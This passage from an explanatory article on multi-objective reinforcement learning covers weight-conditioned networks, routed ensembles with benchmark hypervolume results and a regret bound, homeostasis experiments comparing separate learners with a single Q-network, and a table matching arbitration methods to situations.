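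The preprint *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network that trains on each experience with both the current objective weights and a set drawn at random from those it has already met. Without the earlier weights, the network could learn the current trade-off and forget the others. The agent also keeps a deliberately varied store of past experiences. Abels and colleagues report that this combination outperformed methods adapted from earlier work in all their tasks and patterns of weight change.

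*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) points out another advantage. The policies for different weights share parameters, so what the network learns under one trade-off can help with another. The network's Q-values also describe a policy that serves all the objectives under the given weights, which avoids the false assumption that each objective will control future actions.

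Routed ensembles train a small set of complete policies. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) score every policy on each recorded run, using the weights that applied to that run. They assign the run to the policy with the highest score, and each policy trains only on the runs assigned to it.

When the user sets new weights, the agent follows the policy with the highest weighted return. Suppose three policies have returns of (10,0), (7,7) and (0,10). With equal weights, the agent follows the second policy, which scores 7. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it follows the first, which scores 9. Mixing the policies can't beat the best single policy, because the weighted score of a mixture is an average of the policies' scores.

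Zhang and colleagues compared the ensembles with several other methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns lies below the policies found. These are the results for three simulated robots, in millions for the first and tens of millions for the others:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed ensemble | 5.17 ± 0.16 | 1.83 ± 0.14 | 2.03 ± 0.16 |
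| Q-Pensieve | 4.85 ± 0.06 | 1.61 ± 0.32 | 1.83 ± 0.28 |
| GPI-LS | 5.00 ± 0.15 | 1.50 ± 0.12 | 1.85 ± 0.24 |
| CAPQL | 3.29 ± 0.18 | 1.39 ± 0.13 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |

Q-Pensieve, GPI-LS and CAPQL all use networks that take the weights as input. The ensemble had the highest average each time, but its lead over the next-best method was often about as large as the reported variation. In Deep-Sea-Treasure, it led Envelope, an earlier weight-conditioned method, more clearly, by 1,100 to 790.

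In a synthetic task with four conflicting objectives, the ensemble also did much better than a method with one policy per objective. This shows that single-objective specialists can be a poor set to choose from. The result isn't direct evidence against W-learning, because W-learning switches between specialists from step to step, while routing picks one policy for a whole run.

The theory behind the ensembles explains when they should help. Zhang and colleagues bound the regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy for each set of weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound after T runs of H steps grows as

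H √( C (1 + Γ) T )

where C measures how hard the task is to explore and Γ how much the underlying policies differ in the states and actions they visit. Γ is 0 if they all behave alike. When the researchers moved two goals further apart, Γ rose from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1, and the reduction in regret from routing rose from 0 to 5.8 and then to 36.

The bound assumes that mixing a few policies can reproduce the best behaviour for any weights. In the Hopper task this was only roughly true, since a sizeable error remained even with 15 policies. Routed ensembles also use weighted sums, so they can't select a return like (4,4) in the earlier example.

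Separate learners therefore adapt more easily than a single learner with fixed weights, but a weight-conditioned network or a routed ensemble can respond to new weights just as quickly. Separate learners are still easier to adapt when the objectives themselves change, because a designer can add a learner for a new objective, while a weight-conditioned network would need new inputs and outputs and more training. The Deep W-Networks experiments described earlier did not include either alternative, so a direct comparison is still missing.

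### Does dividing the agent help it learn?

Dulberg and colleagues tested separate learners in a task based on homeostasis, the way an animal keeps quantities such as water and blood sugar near the right levels. An agent on a grid had to keep four internal levels at 5. Each level started at 0.5, fell slightly on every step, and rose when the agent reached the matching resource. The resources were in different places, so staying near one meant neglecting the others.

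One agent used a single deep Q-network trained on a combined reward. The other used four smaller networks, one for each level, and added their Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters in total and received the same readings, so the separate learners had no advantage from smaller states.

The single network needed a well-chosen period of random exploration, but with almost no random exploration, the agent with four networks matched or beat the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the four networks explore for one another, since a move that serves one of them takes the others somewhere new. They chose the discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single network, which makes the four-network agent's result more convincing.

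Halfway through another test, one of the levels was fixed at 20, far outside the range the agents had experienced. The agent with four networks kept the other three levels steady, while the single-network agent's control of them deteriorated and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain much of this difference. The single network's reward was the reduction in

D = √( Σ_i d_i⁴ )

where d_i is the distance of level i from its target. If only one level is off target, moving it from a distance of 1 to 0.9 earns a reward of 0.19. With another level stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement earns less than 0.001, because 15⁴ dominates the sum. Each of the four separate networks had its own reward, so the stuck level did not shrink the rewards for the other three. A single network trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

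A larger study by the same researchers, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reported similar benefits in various simulated environments. The agents with separate learners explored without being prompted and coped better when the environment changed. They also maintained their internal levels well as the number of needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the learners as competing when the agent selects an action.

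These studies are evidence for dividing an agent into separate learners, but not for any particular way of arbitrating between them. The 2022 agent used the summed-values rule, so its success is not evidence of whether W-learning would have done better or worse.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The trade-off is known and fixed, and averages matter | One learner with a weighted sum of rewards | Can't reach concave parts of the Pareto front |
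| The weights will change but the objectives won't | Weight-conditioned network or routed ensemble | Needs training across many weights |
| The designer will add or remove objectives | Separate learners | Q-learning assumes future control, and Sarsa-style values need relearning |
| Learners share actions, and one may lose a chance for good | Pure rule, minimising the worst loss | Can accept a large total loss |
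| Learners have different actions | Largest-value rule or learned W-values | Both depend on reward scales, and W-values take time to learn |
| No objective's total return should be very low | Max-min method | May need random choices |
| An average over many runs must meet a fixed standard | Choice between complete policies | Impractical if there are many possible policies |
| Reward scales differ, but an overall score exists | Learned controller | Someone has to write the overall score |
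| Reward scales differ, and no overall score exists | Variance voting | Irrelevant extreme actions can change the result |
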